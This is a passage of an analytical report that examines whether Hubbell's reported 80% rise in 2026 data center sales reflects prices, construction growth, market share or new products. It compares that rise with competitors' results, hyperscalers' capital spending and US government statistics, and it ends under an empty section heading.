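Hubbell expects prices to add three to four points to sales across the whole company in 2026. Electrical Solutions probably raised prices more than Utility Solutions did, since price increases added a mid-single-digit percentage to its sales in the second quarter and a low-single-digit percentage to those of Utility Solutions. If prices for data center products rose 6%, an 80% rise in sales would mean that volume grew about 70%.

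The timing of price increases makes the third quarter hard to judge. Hubbell raised prices at the start of the second quarter because copper, aluminum and steel had become more expensive. Capozzoli said in April that new prices take 30 to 60 days to work through existing orders, so the third quarter was probably the first to show their full effect. But he also expected the total contribution from prices to shrink from the third quarter onward. Hubbell had also raised prices during 2025, and the year-earlier sales now included those increases.

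Prices for data center products may have risen faster than the segment's average, because many of them contain a lot of copper and builders in a hurry have little reason to negotiate over the price of plugs. But if prices rose 10%, volume still grew 64%. Prices would have to have risen 29% for volume growth to be only 40%, and Hubbell has reported no price increase close to that.

"Volume" here means sales at constant prices. It doesn't count connectors or racks, because builders can switch to fewer, larger connectors.

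### More construction or more Hubbell products in each project

Hubbell's volume can grow because builders put up more data centers or because each data center contains more of Hubbell's products. These two effects multiply, so if volume rose 73% and construction rose 40%, Hubbell's volume per unit of construction rose about 24% (1.40 × 1.24 ≈ 1.73). The table gives other combinations that produce 73%.

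| Growth in data center construction | Required growth in Hubbell's volume per unit of construction |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 73% | none |

Hubbell's sales alone can't show which row is right. The company's managers named causes of both kinds. In April, Capozzoli said construction was accelerating among hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, and colocation companies, which rent out space in their data centers. He also saw no unusual buying ahead of the price increases, so early orders don't seem to have inflated the growth by then. 24/7 Wall St. lists data center demand as a cause of the segment's third-quarter growth, along with content gains and added capacity.

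A content gain means that a project uses more of one supplier's products, either because the supplier takes business from a competitor or because the building's design changes. Hubbell has been trying to take business from competitors. Bakker said in February that the company had "positioned our sales force to gain share in attractive vertical markets", meaning groups of customers in one line of business, such as data centers. The managers of Electrical Solutions have spent several years bringing its businesses together so that they can sell to these customers jointly. A builder that already buys Hubbell's grounding connectors, for example, might then also order its plugs.

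Capozzoli credited this strategy and new products with helping Hubbell grow faster than the market in important customer groups. This is the company's own assessment and may be too favorable, but it is a reason not to attribute the full 80% to growth in construction.

Some of Hubbell's sales follow construction closely. Capozzoli said that major data center customers specify products from Burndy, Hubbell's brand of connectors and grounding equipment. Specifying a product means naming it in the building's design. If a customer repeats the design at ten sites instead of five, Burndy sells that customer twice as much without having to win any new business.

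### New products

Hubbell launched PowerGain in December 2025, after the quarter used as the base for the 80% comparison. That quarter therefore includes no ordinary PowerGain sales, so nearly all PowerGain sales a year later count toward growth, except those that replaced sales of older Hubbell products.

Hubbell can sell more PowerGain without anyone building more data centers, because the product may replace something the builder would otherwise have used. If it replaces a competitor's connector, Hubbell gains market share. If it replaces a hardwired joint, the builder spends more on connectors and less on labor for the same building. If it replaces an older Hubbell plug, Hubbell's sales rise only by the difference in price.

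Hubbell has not disclosed PowerGain's sales. The product line is less than a year old, so it would have had to grow extremely fast to account for much of a $72 million increase. But builders that choose PowerGain for the racks might also buy ordinary Hubbell products for the rest of the hall, in which case the line would contribute more than its own sales.

Quartr's June summary also mentions Line Defender and equipment that measures power quality, which are new products sold to both utilities and data centers. It lists them under grid automation, which is part of Utility Solutions, so they probably have little to do with the 80% rise.

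### Added capacity

More factory capacity lets a supplier fill orders that it would otherwise lose or delay, though it doesn't create demand. In February, Capozzoli gave the example of Burndy, which makes copper lugs, the fittings that let workers bolt cable ends to equipment. Hubbell installed four enclosed, automated work cells that combine six manual steps into one continuous process. The cells cut processing time for some products from days to minutes and need less labor and floor space.

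Hubbell has expanded capacity mostly at existing plants, and access to workers is the main constraint in fast-growing areas, according to Quartr's *Hubbell (HUBB) JPMorgan Industrials Conference 2026 summary* (2026). This approach seems fairly cheap, since the whole company spent $78 million on plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, up 18% from a year earlier. Hubbell also built up stock, as Capozzoli had said it would for data center components. Inventories, excluding NSI's, rose by $79 million in those six months, compared with $15 million in the first half of 2025. These figures cover both segments, so only part of the extra stock was for data centers.

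Whether sales from Hubbell's added capacity reflect more construction depends on what customers did before that capacity existed. A builder who needs an ordinary plug or lug can usually buy one from another manufacturer, and has reason not to wait, since a missing connector could hold up a hall full of expensive servers. When Hubbell can fill such an order from stock, it is probably taking a sale from a competitor. But skids require more design work, so a builder might wait for one, and a jump in skid sales can then reflect orders placed months earlier.

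Components probably drove most of the growth, because skid capacity was limited. In April, skids made up roughly half of the data center business, and Capozzoli said the original forecast, which had data center sales growing by a mid-teens percentage, already accounted for them. If skids were half of a $90 million base and grew 15%, they would rise from $45 million to about $52 million. Components would then have to rise from $45 million to about $110 million, or nearly 145%, for the total to grow 80%. Even if Hubbell found the capacity to increase skid sales by 40%, components would have to grow 120%.

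Data center construction alone can't easily explain an 80% rise in sales. Hubbell may have had products in stock when other suppliers were running short, or its distributors may have been building up their own inventories. If most competitors' sales to data centers also grew by 60% or 80%, Hubbell's growth came largely from the growth of the market, but if theirs grew much less, Hubbell was gaining market share.

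## What other electrical suppliers reported

Four of Hubbell's larger competitors published third-quarter results between October 20 and November 3, 2026. Each sells a different range of equipment:

- Vertiv makes power and cooling equipment, mostly for data centers. Its products include battery backup systems, busway and liquid cooling.
- nVent makes enclosures, liquid cooling systems, and grounding and fastening parts.
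- ABB, a Swiss engineering group, sells switchgear, circuit breakers and battery backup systems, as well as motors and factory automation.
- Eaton sells equipment for almost every stage between the grid and the rack, including pin-and-sleeve connectors that compete with Hubbell's. It also makes aircraft and vehicle parts.

### Growth in sales

Vertiv is the easiest supplier to compare with Hubbell because it does most of its business in data centers and reports organic growth. Its third-quarter sales were $4.313 billion, 61% more than a year earlier (Vertiv, 2026). About 55 points of that growth were organic and six came from acquisitions, according to 张's article *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Organic sales rose 66% in the Americas, 48% in Asia and the Pacific, and 19% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Hubbell sells mainly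 in the United States, so its 80% is best compared with Vertiv's 66% in the Americas.

Vertiv also services equipment it has already installed. Worldwide, its services and spare parts grew 18% organically, while its products grew 64%. Hubbell sells almost nothing but products, and Vertiv's product sales in the Americas probably grew by somewhat more than 66%, which would bring its growth a little closer to Hubbell's.

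nVent had total sales of $1.51 billion, and its Systems Protection segment, which makes enclosures and liquid cooling, grew 53.4% (24/7 Wall St.'s *nVent Electric (NVT) Q3 2026* (2026)). Its managers now expect data center sales of more than $2 billion in 2026, or over $500 million in an average quarter. That is about three times the middle estimate for Hubbell's data center sales in the third quarter.

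The 53.4% excludes Maverick Power, a power distribution business that nVent finished buying on October 1, the day after the quarter ended. But 24/7 Wall St. gives no organic growth rate, so earlier acquisitions may have contributed to the growth. The $2 billion forecast covers all of 2026 and could include three months of Maverick's sales.

nVent's data center sales probably grew faster than the segment, because the segment also sells enclosures to factories and other slower-growing customers. Suppose data centers made up half of the segment a year earlier and the other half grew 10%. Data center sales would then have had to grow 97% for the whole segment to grow 53.4%. The true split may be quite different, but nVent could well have matched Hubbell's 80%.

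| Company | What grew | Growth | Organic | Region | Quarterly sales a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbell | Data center sales | more than 80% | Yes | Mainly United States | about $90 million (estimate) |
| Vertiv | All sales in the Americas | 66% | Yes | Americas | about $1.7 billion |
| Vertiv | All sales | 55% | Yes | World | about $2.7 billion |
| nVent | Systems Protection sales | 53% | Unclear | World | less than $1 billion |

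Vertiv's earlier sales are calculated from its growth rates. The limit for nVent is based on the company's total sales. Even if Systems Protection had brought in all $1.51 billion, its sales a year earlier would have been only $984 million.

ABB and Eaton are harder to compare because data centers are a smaller part of their business. Höiseth (2026) reported in *JUST NU* that ABB's sales grew 14% organically to $9.701 billion. Eaton (2026) also reported 14% organic growth in the second quarter. Hubbell as a whole grew 11% in the third quarter, slightly less than either. Its 80% figure stands out partly because it excludes most of the company's business.

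### Growth in orders

Some competitors reported larger percentage increases than Hubbell, but in orders rather than sales. ABB's data center orders at least doubled, and its total orders rose 40% to a record $12.055 billion (EconoTimes' *ABB Orders Jump 40% to Record as Data Center Orders Surge* (2026)). Vertiv's organic orders more than doubled.

ABB's total orders grew by about $3.4 billion. If data center orders doubled and other orders didn't fall, data center orders were at most $3.4 billion a year earlier. They could have been far smaller, since "triple-digit" growth means anything from 100% to 999%.

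Orders and sales can grow at very different rates. Vertiv (2026) reported that its organic orders rose about 252% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while its organic sales rose 19%. A few customers can order equipment for several large sites in the same quarter, and the supplier needs many months to build and deliver it. ABB had a smaller gap in the third quarter of 2026, when it received $1.24 of orders for every dollar of sales.

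Order growth also depends heavily on the quarter used as the base. Vertiv's figures make it possible to follow this over a year:

1. In the third quarter of 2025, Vertiv had sales of about $2.68 billion, and Vertiv put its book-to-bill ratio at about 1.4. Orders were therefore about $3.75 billion.
2. In the fourth quarter, orders rose 117% from the third, to about $8.1 billion.
3. In the third quarter of 2026, orders were more than double those of a year earlier, so they came to at least $7.5 billion.

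If orders only just doubled, Vertiv received slightly less new business in the third quarter of 2026 than in the fourth quarter of 2025, when orders were $8.1 billion. The next year-on-year comparison will be with that quarter, so order growth would drop from over 100% to about zero even if orders stayed at $8 billion.

Customers can cancel or postpone orders, so orders are weaker evidence of construction than sales are. But Vertiv's customers have already paid a lot for goods it has not yet delivered. Its deferred revenue, which is mainly these payments, rose from $1.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $4.1 billion at the end of September 2026. Its inventories rose from $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion over the same nine months. Vertiv evidently expects to deliver much of what customers have ordered.

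Eaton compares orders over the latest twelve months with those over the previous twelve. It reported that orders in its Electrical Americas segment were up 7% on this basis in the third quarter of 2025 and 41% in the second quarter of 2026. Comparing full years smooths out single large orders but takes longer to show a change in demand, so growth in the most recent quarter may have been much higher than 41%. For example, if orders were equal in each quarter of one year, then grew 10%, 30%, 50% and 74% in the corresponding quarters of the next, the twelve-month figure would be 41%.

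In the third quarter of 2025, Eaton's data center orders rose close to 70% and its data center sales about 40% (The Motley Fool's *Eaton (ETN) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). Over the preceding twelve months, its data center orders were 1.7 times its data center sales. If Eaton delivered all those orders within the following year, its data center sales would rise 70%.

This makes Hubbell's growth in 2026 less surprising. Builders order switchgear early but don't need plugs and receptacles until they fit out the server halls. Some of the connectors Hubbell sold in the summer of 2026 probably went into buildings whose switchgear had been on order since 2025. Eaton's orders rose 70% and Hubbell's sales rose 80% a year later, which fits that sequence, although two growth rates are weak evidence.

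On November 3, 2026, Eaton raised its full-year organic growth forecast after reporting higher third-quarter sales and earnings (dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026)). The forecast covers the whole company, including aircraft parts, so it is only indirect evidence that the data center orders were turning into sales.

### Whether 80% is high

Hubbell's data center sales grew faster than Vertiv's sales in any region, but the difference from the Americas, where Vertiv's sales grew 66%, is small. If the market had also grown 66%, Hubbell's share would have risen by about 8% (1.80 / 1.66 ≈ 1.08). From the middle estimate of $90 million, 66% growth would have taken Hubbell's data center sales to about $150 million, and 80% growth took them to about $162 million. One large delivery of power skids could account for the extra $12 million.

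The gap between Hubbell and Vertiv looks wider over a longer period. Vertiv's sales grew only 24% in the second quarter of 2026, and its managers attributed part of the shortfall to the timing of projects. Some of those sales probably moved into the third quarter, making that quarter look unusually strong. Growth across the two quarters averaged about 43% for Vertiv and 73% for Hubbell's data center business, a gap of about 30 percentage points, even though Vertiv's figure includes acquisitions.

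Hubbell is also ahead in forecasts for the full year. Vertiv now expects organic growth of 38% in 2026, up from the 31% it forecast in July (Vertiv, 2026). Hubbell's data center sales grew by an average of about 62% over the first three quarters. Vertiv expects organic growth of around 50% in the fourth quarter, which may narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

Vertiv's growth is probably higher than the market's. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it credited its orders partly to "increased market penetration", which is close to the phrase Bakker used about Hubbell a year later. nVent's chief executive, Beth Wozniak, attributed about 30 percentage points of overall sales growth to new products. Some of those products presumably replaced older nVent models, but others may have taken sales from competitors. Vertiv, nVent and Hubbell can all gain share, even in the same products,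 if they take business from smaller firms that don't publish results.

A supplier can also grow by selling more kinds of equipment for each building. On its call in November 2025, Eaton said it sold between $1.2 million and $2.4 million of equipment per megawatt of data center capacity (StatementDog's *伊頓 (ETN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Buying Boyd, which makes liquid cooling equipment, would raise the top of that range by 25%, to $3 million, with no extra construction. Eaton's organic growth rate would exclude Boyd at first, but it would include any similar gain from a product that Eaton developed itself. Vertiv and nVent also sell liquid cooling, which AI racks need much more of than ordinary servers do, so both may have grown faster than construction.

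On the same call, Eaton said it expected the data center market to grow by more than 17% a year, less than half the rate at which its own data center sales were rising. Given the orders that suppliers received over the following year, that forecast looks far too low for 2026.

These results best fit market growth of between 40% and 65% in the third quarter. The lower end is close to Vertiv's average over two quarters, and the upper end is close to its organic growth in the Americas. This rough estimate measures spending on equipment, including price rises, not the amount of capacity under construction.

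If the market grew 40%, Hubbell's sales would have risen from $90 million to $126 million with no gain in market share. If it grew 65%, they would have reached about $149 million. Market growth therefore accounts for between half and four-fifths of Hubbell's estimated $72 million increase. The remaining $14 million to $36 million came from a larger share or more Hubbell products in each project.

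A gain of that size is easy to make from a small base. Vertiv's organic sales in the Americas grew by about $1.1 billion in the same quarter, so Hubbell's competitors could have lost $36 million in sales to Hubbell with little effect on their own growth. Hubbell is also too small to change the combined growth rate much. Adding its estimated data center sales to Vertiv's organic sales in the Americas raises the rate from 66.2% to only 66.9%.

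### Disappointing results

Vertiv had the weakest regional result, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its organic sales were down 3.3% over the first nine months of 2026 despite the 19% rise in the third quarter. Vertiv sells mostly to data centers, so those in the region probably bought less from it in the first half of the year. The company may have lost business to European rivals, or construction may have been slow. Either way, the growth that Hubbell and Vertiv reported in America is a poor guide to growth in the rest of the world.

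Vertiv's total sales in the second quarter were also slightly below analysts' expectations. Third-quarter sales then beat the top of the company's forecast by more than 12%, which supports its explanation that projects had been running late. Vertiv raised its sales forecast for the year by $650 million, but about $563 million of that came from third-quarter sales exceeding the middle of the forecast range, so the outlook for the fourth quarter improved much less.

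ABB's orders beat analysts' expectations for the ninth quarter in a row, but its sales were about $50 million, or 0.5%, below the average forecast. That shortfall is too small to be much evidence about data centers, particularly since ABB also sells motors and factory automation.

ABB's shares fell 5.5% that morning, while Siemens's fell 4.1% and Schneider Electric's fell 2.8%. In Morningstar's *ABB Shares Slide After AI Concerns Eclipse Results* (2026), Adria Calatayud of Dow Jones attributed the falls to a broad retreat from AI-related stocks as investors worried about rising borrowing costs. Builders finance some data centers with debt, so higher borrowing costs could reduce equipment orders later, but they can't have had much effect on equipment deliveries between July and September.

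Lieb, the Morningstar analyst who also covers Hubbell, raised his uncertainty rating for Eaton to "High" after the third-quarter results (Morningstar's *ETN*). He said Eaton's growth was accelerating and becoming less predictable. A year earlier, growth in Electrical Americas had slowed, which Eaton blamed on weak housing and some postponed orders.

### Which figures companies announce

A company can usually choose among several growth rates, and they may differ widely. In the third quarter of 2025, Eaton published all of these:

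| What grew at Eaton | Growth |
|---|---|
| Orders in Electrical Americas, over twelve months | 7% |
| Backlog in Electrical Americas | 20% |
| Data center sales | about 40% |
| Data center orders | close to 70% |

A journalist could have accurately used any of the four figures in a headline about demand for electrical equipment. Eaton published all four, so readers could see how much the choice of figure mattered. Hubbell gave a growth rate for data center sales but no dollar amount, and ABB gave only a very wide range for the growth of its data center orders.

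Companies can also stop publishing a figure. In October 2025, Vertiv's results included a backlog of $9.5 billion and a book-to-bill ratio of about 1.4. 张 points out that the results it published a year later contained neither. Orders were growing much faster than sales and the backlog was almost certainly larger, so Vertiv had little to hide. But without the two figures, investors couldn't calculate how long the backlog would keep its factories busy or tell whether any customers had canceled.

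A supplier also has more reason to tell investors about data center sales that grew 80% than about sales that grew 15%. With 15% growth, it would more likely talk about something else and report only the total for the segment. The average of announced growth rates will therefore tend to be higher than the growth of the market.

Even complete figures from Vertiv, nVent, ABB and Eaton would leave out much of the industry, including Schneider Electric and Siemens, which are among the largest makers of switchgear. Legrand, a French company, sells busway and rack power distribution units, which makes it one of Hubbell's closest competitors in equipment near the server rack. Strong growth at Legrand would suggest that builders were buying more of this equipment from all suppliers, and weak growth that Hubbell had taken some of Legrand's customers.

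### Differing definitions and double counting

Data center sales have no standard definition. Like Hubbell, other suppliers must decide whether to count goods sold through distributors and grid equipment that utilities install to serve data centers. The products also differ. Much of what Vertiv and nVent sell to data centers is cooling equipment, whereas Hubbell sells them mainly electrical parts. The definition affects reported growth as well as reported sales. If sales of substation equipment are growing 20% and sales of rack connectors 100%, a company that counts both will report slower growth than one that counts only the connectors.

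Suppliers also sell to one another, so adding up their sales can count the same equipment twice. Suppose a manufacturer sells $2 million of circuit breakers to a company that builds power skids. That company installs them in a skid and sells the skid to a data center for $10 million. If both companies count these as data center sales, they report $12 million in total, although the data center spent only $10 million.

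If the overlap stays the same from year to year, it makes the market look larger but doesn't change the growth rate. But a change in how builders buy can distort the growth rate. For example, a builder might buy the breakers directly for $2 million in the first year and everything else from the skid company for $8 million. The two suppliers report $10 million. In the second year, the builder orders a complete skid for $10 million, and the skid company buys the breakers itself. The suppliers now report $12 million, 20% more for the same equipment, and the skid company's own sales rise 25%.

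Builders are buying more factory-assembled equipment to save time on site, so some sales are probably being counted twice. Hubbell's skid business may buy breakers from a competitor, and its connectors may go into another company's cabinets. The effect on Hubbell's 80% rise is probably small, because skid production was short of capacity and most of the growth came from components. Double counting matters more for anyone who adds up the sales of Vertiv, Eaton, ABB and their suppliers to estimate how much data centers spend.

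## What data center builders and government statistics show

Spending by data center owners is another check on Hubbell's reported 80% rise. Owners pay for each piece of equipment only once, so their spending avoids the double counting that can occur in suppliers' combined sales. Four of the largest owners, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, report quarterly capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers.

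### Capital expenditure in the third quarter

| Company | July to September 2026 | A year earlier | Growth | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $34 billion (estimate) | about 120% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $24.0 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion | 30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $19.4 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |
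| All four | $207.4 billion | about $112 billion | about 85% | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's quarterly figure comes from a report on its earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Meta's come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Microsoft's latest spending figure comes from *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), and its year-earlier figure comes from Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company. Oracle is another large builder, but its fiscal quarters end a month earlier than the other companies' quarters, so its spending figures cover different months.

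Amazon's year-earlier figure is an estimate based on its annual totals. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow and free cash flow, which is what remains after purchases of property and equipment. Subtracting the second from the first gives purchases of $115.9 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 and $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, a rise of 82%. Amazon spent $128 billion in calendar 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). If purchases rose by the same amount each quarter, these totals imply about $34 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

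The four companies' combined growth of 85% is close to Hubbell's 80%, and Meta's growth matches Hubbell's. But growth at the individual companies ranges from 30% to about 120%, and the combined figure depends on how Microsoft counts.

Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. The tenant therefore records most of the value when the lease begins, although it pays over many years. Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment was $39.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Using the cash figures instead of the totals raises the four companies' growth from about 85% to about 108%.

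The other companies' definitions differ too. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases, and Amazon subtracts proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. These differences matter little when one company's spending doubles, but they make the combined growth rate less precise than it looks.

### Chips and servers compared with buildings and power

Most of this money goes to things Hubbell doesn't sell. Microsoft splits its spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived assets, which include buildings and data center leases. In the third quarter of 2026, short-lived assets took about three-quarters of the total, up from about two-thirds in the preceding three quarters, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. A year earlier, the two categories were roughly equal.

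Applying those shares to the totals gives very different growth rates for the two groups:

| Microsoft's spending | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived assets | about $17.5 billion | about $34 billion | up about 94% |
| Long-lived assets | about $17.5 billion | about $11 billion | down about 35% |
| Total | $34.9 billion | $45.2 billion | up 30% |

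Microsoft may not have cut construction, though. The gap between its total and its cash spending shrank from more than $15 billion to about $6 billion. Microsoft attributed the difference in growth between the two to a smaller share of finance leases and to the delay between receiving goods and paying for them. If leases account for most of the change, spending on its own buildings could have been flat or higher. Microsoft also added 24 data centers during the quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). It had more than 400 a year earlier, so the number of sites grew by up to 6% in three months, although a count of sites doesn't show how much power they use.

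Leases also loosen the link between recorded capital expenditure and purchases of electrical equipment. When Microsoft leases a finished building, the landlord has already bought the switchgear and much of the wiring, so Hubbell may have sold its parts months before Microsoft recorded any spending. If the lease is too short to count as a finance lease, the building never appears in Microsoft's capital expenditure.

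None of this says how much the other three companies spent on buildings and power. Suppose that half of the four companies' combined spending went to long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2025, as it did at Microsoft. Total spending then rose 85%, and growth in the long-lived part depends on its share a year later:

| Share of spending on long-lived assets in 2026 | Growth in spending on them |
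|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 35% | 30% |
| 25% | −8% |

Suppliers' results pointed to growth of 40% to 65% in data center spending on electrical and cooling equipment. That fits a long-lived share of 38% to 45%, which is plausible if the other companies also shifted toward chips, but less sharply than Microsoft. However, the table also shows that the same 85% total could go with either a construction boom or a small decline.

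Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment also reflects higher prices. Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, said that its spending on processors included higher memory and storage costs, 陆 reports. Expensive memory raises the cost of a server without requiring more electrical equipment, so some of the 94% rise did not add to demand for that equipment. The same is true of spending by any other company that buys servers.

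### Electrical equipment as a share of the total

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it would install about 568,000 in a 92-day quarter. If all of them went into GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips and draw 135 kilowatts each, they would fill about 7,900 racks and need nearly 1,070 megawatts. With a duplicate power supply, the racks would need about 63,000 60-amp feeds.

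This is probably too high for Amazon, which installs many chips of its own design that may use less power, but it gives a sense of scale. Eaton has said it sells $1.2 million to $2.4 million of equipment per megawatt, which would come to $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion for that many racks. That is only about 2% to 3% of Amazon's capital expenditure for the quarter.

Hubbell's data center sales of roughly $160 million, the middle estimate for the quarter, are less than a tenth of one percent of what the four companies spent. Hubbell also has other customers, so even that share overstates how much of the four companies' money reached it. Sales this small could grow 20% or 200% without noticeably changing the buyers' totals.

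The totals also cover more than U.S. data centers. Amazon's forecast includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes. All four companies also build abroad, while Hubbell sells mainly in the United States. But the totals leave out many builders, including the colocation companies that Hubbell's managers named as important customers.

Alphabet's capital expenditure now leaves out some data center equipment, because the company sells complete systems built around its TPU chips to other firms and counts unsold goods as inventory. Its inventories rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet did not explain the increase. If much of it is TPU systems, some of the racks that need connectors will appear later in customers' spending and never in Alphabet's.

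### Quarter by quarter

Comparing several quarters with Hubbell's is less likely to mislead than comparing one. Alphabet published a five-quarter series with its results, and the last four quarters overlap with the growth rates Hubbell has given for data centers.

| Quarter | Alphabet's capital expenditure | Growth from a year earlier | Growth in Hubbell's data center sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $27.9 billion | 95% | more than 60% |
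| First quarter of 2026 | $35.7 billion | 107% | about 40% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $44.9 billion | 100% | about 65% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $51.4 billion | 114% | more than 80% |

Alphabet's spending grew faster than Hubbell's data center sales in every quarter. It didn't slow at the start of 2026, when Hubbell's growth fell to 40%, so a pause in spending by data center builders is an unlikely cause of Hubbell's slowdown. The large deliveries of power skids that Hubbell's managers mentioned for the previous quarter remain a better explanation. Growth in both Alphabet's spending and Hubbell's sales picked up in the third quarter, but four data points from one buyer are weak evidence of a link.

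Amazon's spending is far less even. Its forecast of about $220 billion for 2026 is only $9 billion more than it spent in the twelve months to September, so its fourth-quarter purchases should be about $9 billion higher than a year earlier. On the same assumption of equal quarterly steps, it spent about $37 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and would spend about $46 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, 40% less than in the third quarter.

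Amazon may spend more than it forecast, it may have paid for a lot of hardware at once in the third quarter, or the $75.9 billion may include items that its cash purchases do not. Amazon is very unlikely to be cutting data center construction by 40% from one quarter to the next. Its growth of about 120% isn't a reliable measure of the pace of construction either.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

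The companies' spending plans have mostly risen during the year. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its range from $130 billion to $135 billion. To meet its plan, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, 126% to 162% more than in the same quarter a year earlier.

Microsoft is the exception. Its forecast is about $170 billion, slightly below its earlier forecast, which 财联社 gives as $175 billion. Its third-quarter spending was about $5 billion less than analysts expected, and Hood attributed this partly to outside firms delivering computing capacity late. Microsoft still expects to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter.

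Melissa Otto of S&P Global cited forecasts that industry-wide spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, increases of 96% and 52%. Even if the 2027 forecast is right, a supplier that kept pace with its customers' spending would grow much more slowly than 80% that year. Its sales would still rise by more dollars than in 2026, because they would start from a larger base.

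Three of the four companies are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment equaled 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. Free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion at Meta for the quarter and negative $42.4 billion at Amazon over twelve months, while Microsoft's stayed positive. Such spending can continue for a long time, but it depends more on investors than it did in 2025, which is a reason to be more cautious about forecasts for 2027 than about those for 2026.

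### What the official statistics measure

The growth rates compared with Hubbell's 80% so far all come from companies. Government agencies have no financial stake in the growth rates they publish, and their statistics also cover firms that don't hold earnings calls. But the three most relevant US series cover much wider markets than Hubbell's, so each could show growth far from 80% without contradicting Hubbell's figure.

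| Series | Who supplies the data | What it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction spending (Census Bureau) | Owners of construction projects | Work done on buildings in the United States, including wiring and cooling built into them | Servers, land, projects abroad |
| Shipments and orders of electrical equipment (Census Bureau) | Manufacturers | Output of US factories for all customers | Imports, and any split by type of customer |
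| Producer price indexes (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Manufacturers | Prices US producers receive for specified goods | Imports, and any data center price |

The Census Bureau's construction series is the only one of these with a separate line for data centers, which it lists under offices. Each month the bureau asks the owners of a sample of projects for the value of the work done. That value includes labor, materials, design and the builder's profit, so much of the total, such as spending on concrete and steel, doesn't go to electrical equipment suppliers. Early estimates rely on incomplete replies, and the bureau revises them in later months.

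The construction spending figure includes electrical systems that are part of the building but not servers. An owner could reasonably classify some items either way. For example, a power whip and its connectors might be recorded as building wiring or as computer equipment. Much of what Hubbell sells near the rack is similarly ambiguous, so some of its growth may never appear in construction spending.

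Figures for factory shipments come from a different monthly survey, which is voluntary and covers most US manufacturers with at least $500 million in annual shipments, along with some smaller ones. Its broad category for electrical equipment also includes household appliances, and a narrower one covers goods such as transformers, switchgear and motors. Neither category shows who bought the goods. Both include exports from American factories but leave out imports, such as a transformer that a Texas data center buys from South Korea.

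The survey's figure for new orders is partly a calculation, in which the bureau adds the change in unfilled orders to shipments. A cancellation therefore reduces new orders in the month when the manufacturer removes the order from its books, even if the customer placed it long before. This makes the series a better guide to firm demand than a company's gross order total, but harder to match with a particular quarter's building plans.

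A large rise in data center demand can have little effect on a total this broad. Suppose data centers bought 5% of a factory category in the first year, their purchases rose 80%, and all other purchases rose 3%. The category would grow only about 7%, or a little under 15% if the data center share were 15%. Hubbell's accounts show the same dilution, since the segment that contains its data center business grew 22% organically.

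### Separating price from volume

Shipments and construction spending are measured in current dollars, so higher prices raise them even if nobody makes or builds more. Analysts can remove that effect with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price indexes. Each month the bureau asks a sample of producers what they received for particular products whose specifications stay the same. It publishes separate indexes for transformers, switchgear and current-carrying wiring devices, which include plugs and receptacles.

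Adjusting for price works the same way here as it did for Hubbell's sales. If the value of a category's shipments rose 15% while prices rose 6%, volume grew 8.5% (1.15 / 1.06 ≈ 1.085), so higher prices account for more than two-fifths of the apparent growth. Price matters little to Hubbell's 80% rise, but it is important when comparing that rise with any broad series.

The estimated change in volume also depends on the price index used. If transformer prices had risen 10% and wiring device prices 4%, the same 15% growth in shipments would mean a 4.5% rise in volume using the transformer index and a 10.6% rise using the wiring device index. A careful comparison has to match each price index to shipments of the same product, but published shipment categories are often too broad for that.

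Adjusting construction spending for price changes requires yet another index. The bureau has price indexes for new office, warehouse and industrial buildings, but a data center contains far more power and cooling equipment than any of these. A jump in switchgear prices could barely move an office index.

When a builder switches to a larger connector, the price indexes count the extra spending as higher volume rather than a price increase, so it remains after adjusting for price changes. Products as new as Hubbell's PowerGain may also be missing from the sample for some time. The wiring device index includes outlets for ordinary homes, so a weak housing market could hold it down while prices for heavy connectors rise.

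### When builders buy connectors

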